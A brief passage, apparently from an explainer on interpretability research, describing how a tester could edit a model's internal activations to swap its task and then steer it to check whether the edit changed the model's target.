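To replace the task, a tester could edit those activations instead, changing a question about probability into one about cooking rice. The tester could then steer the model towards body positions. If it returned to cooking rice, that would be good evidence that the first edit had changed its target.
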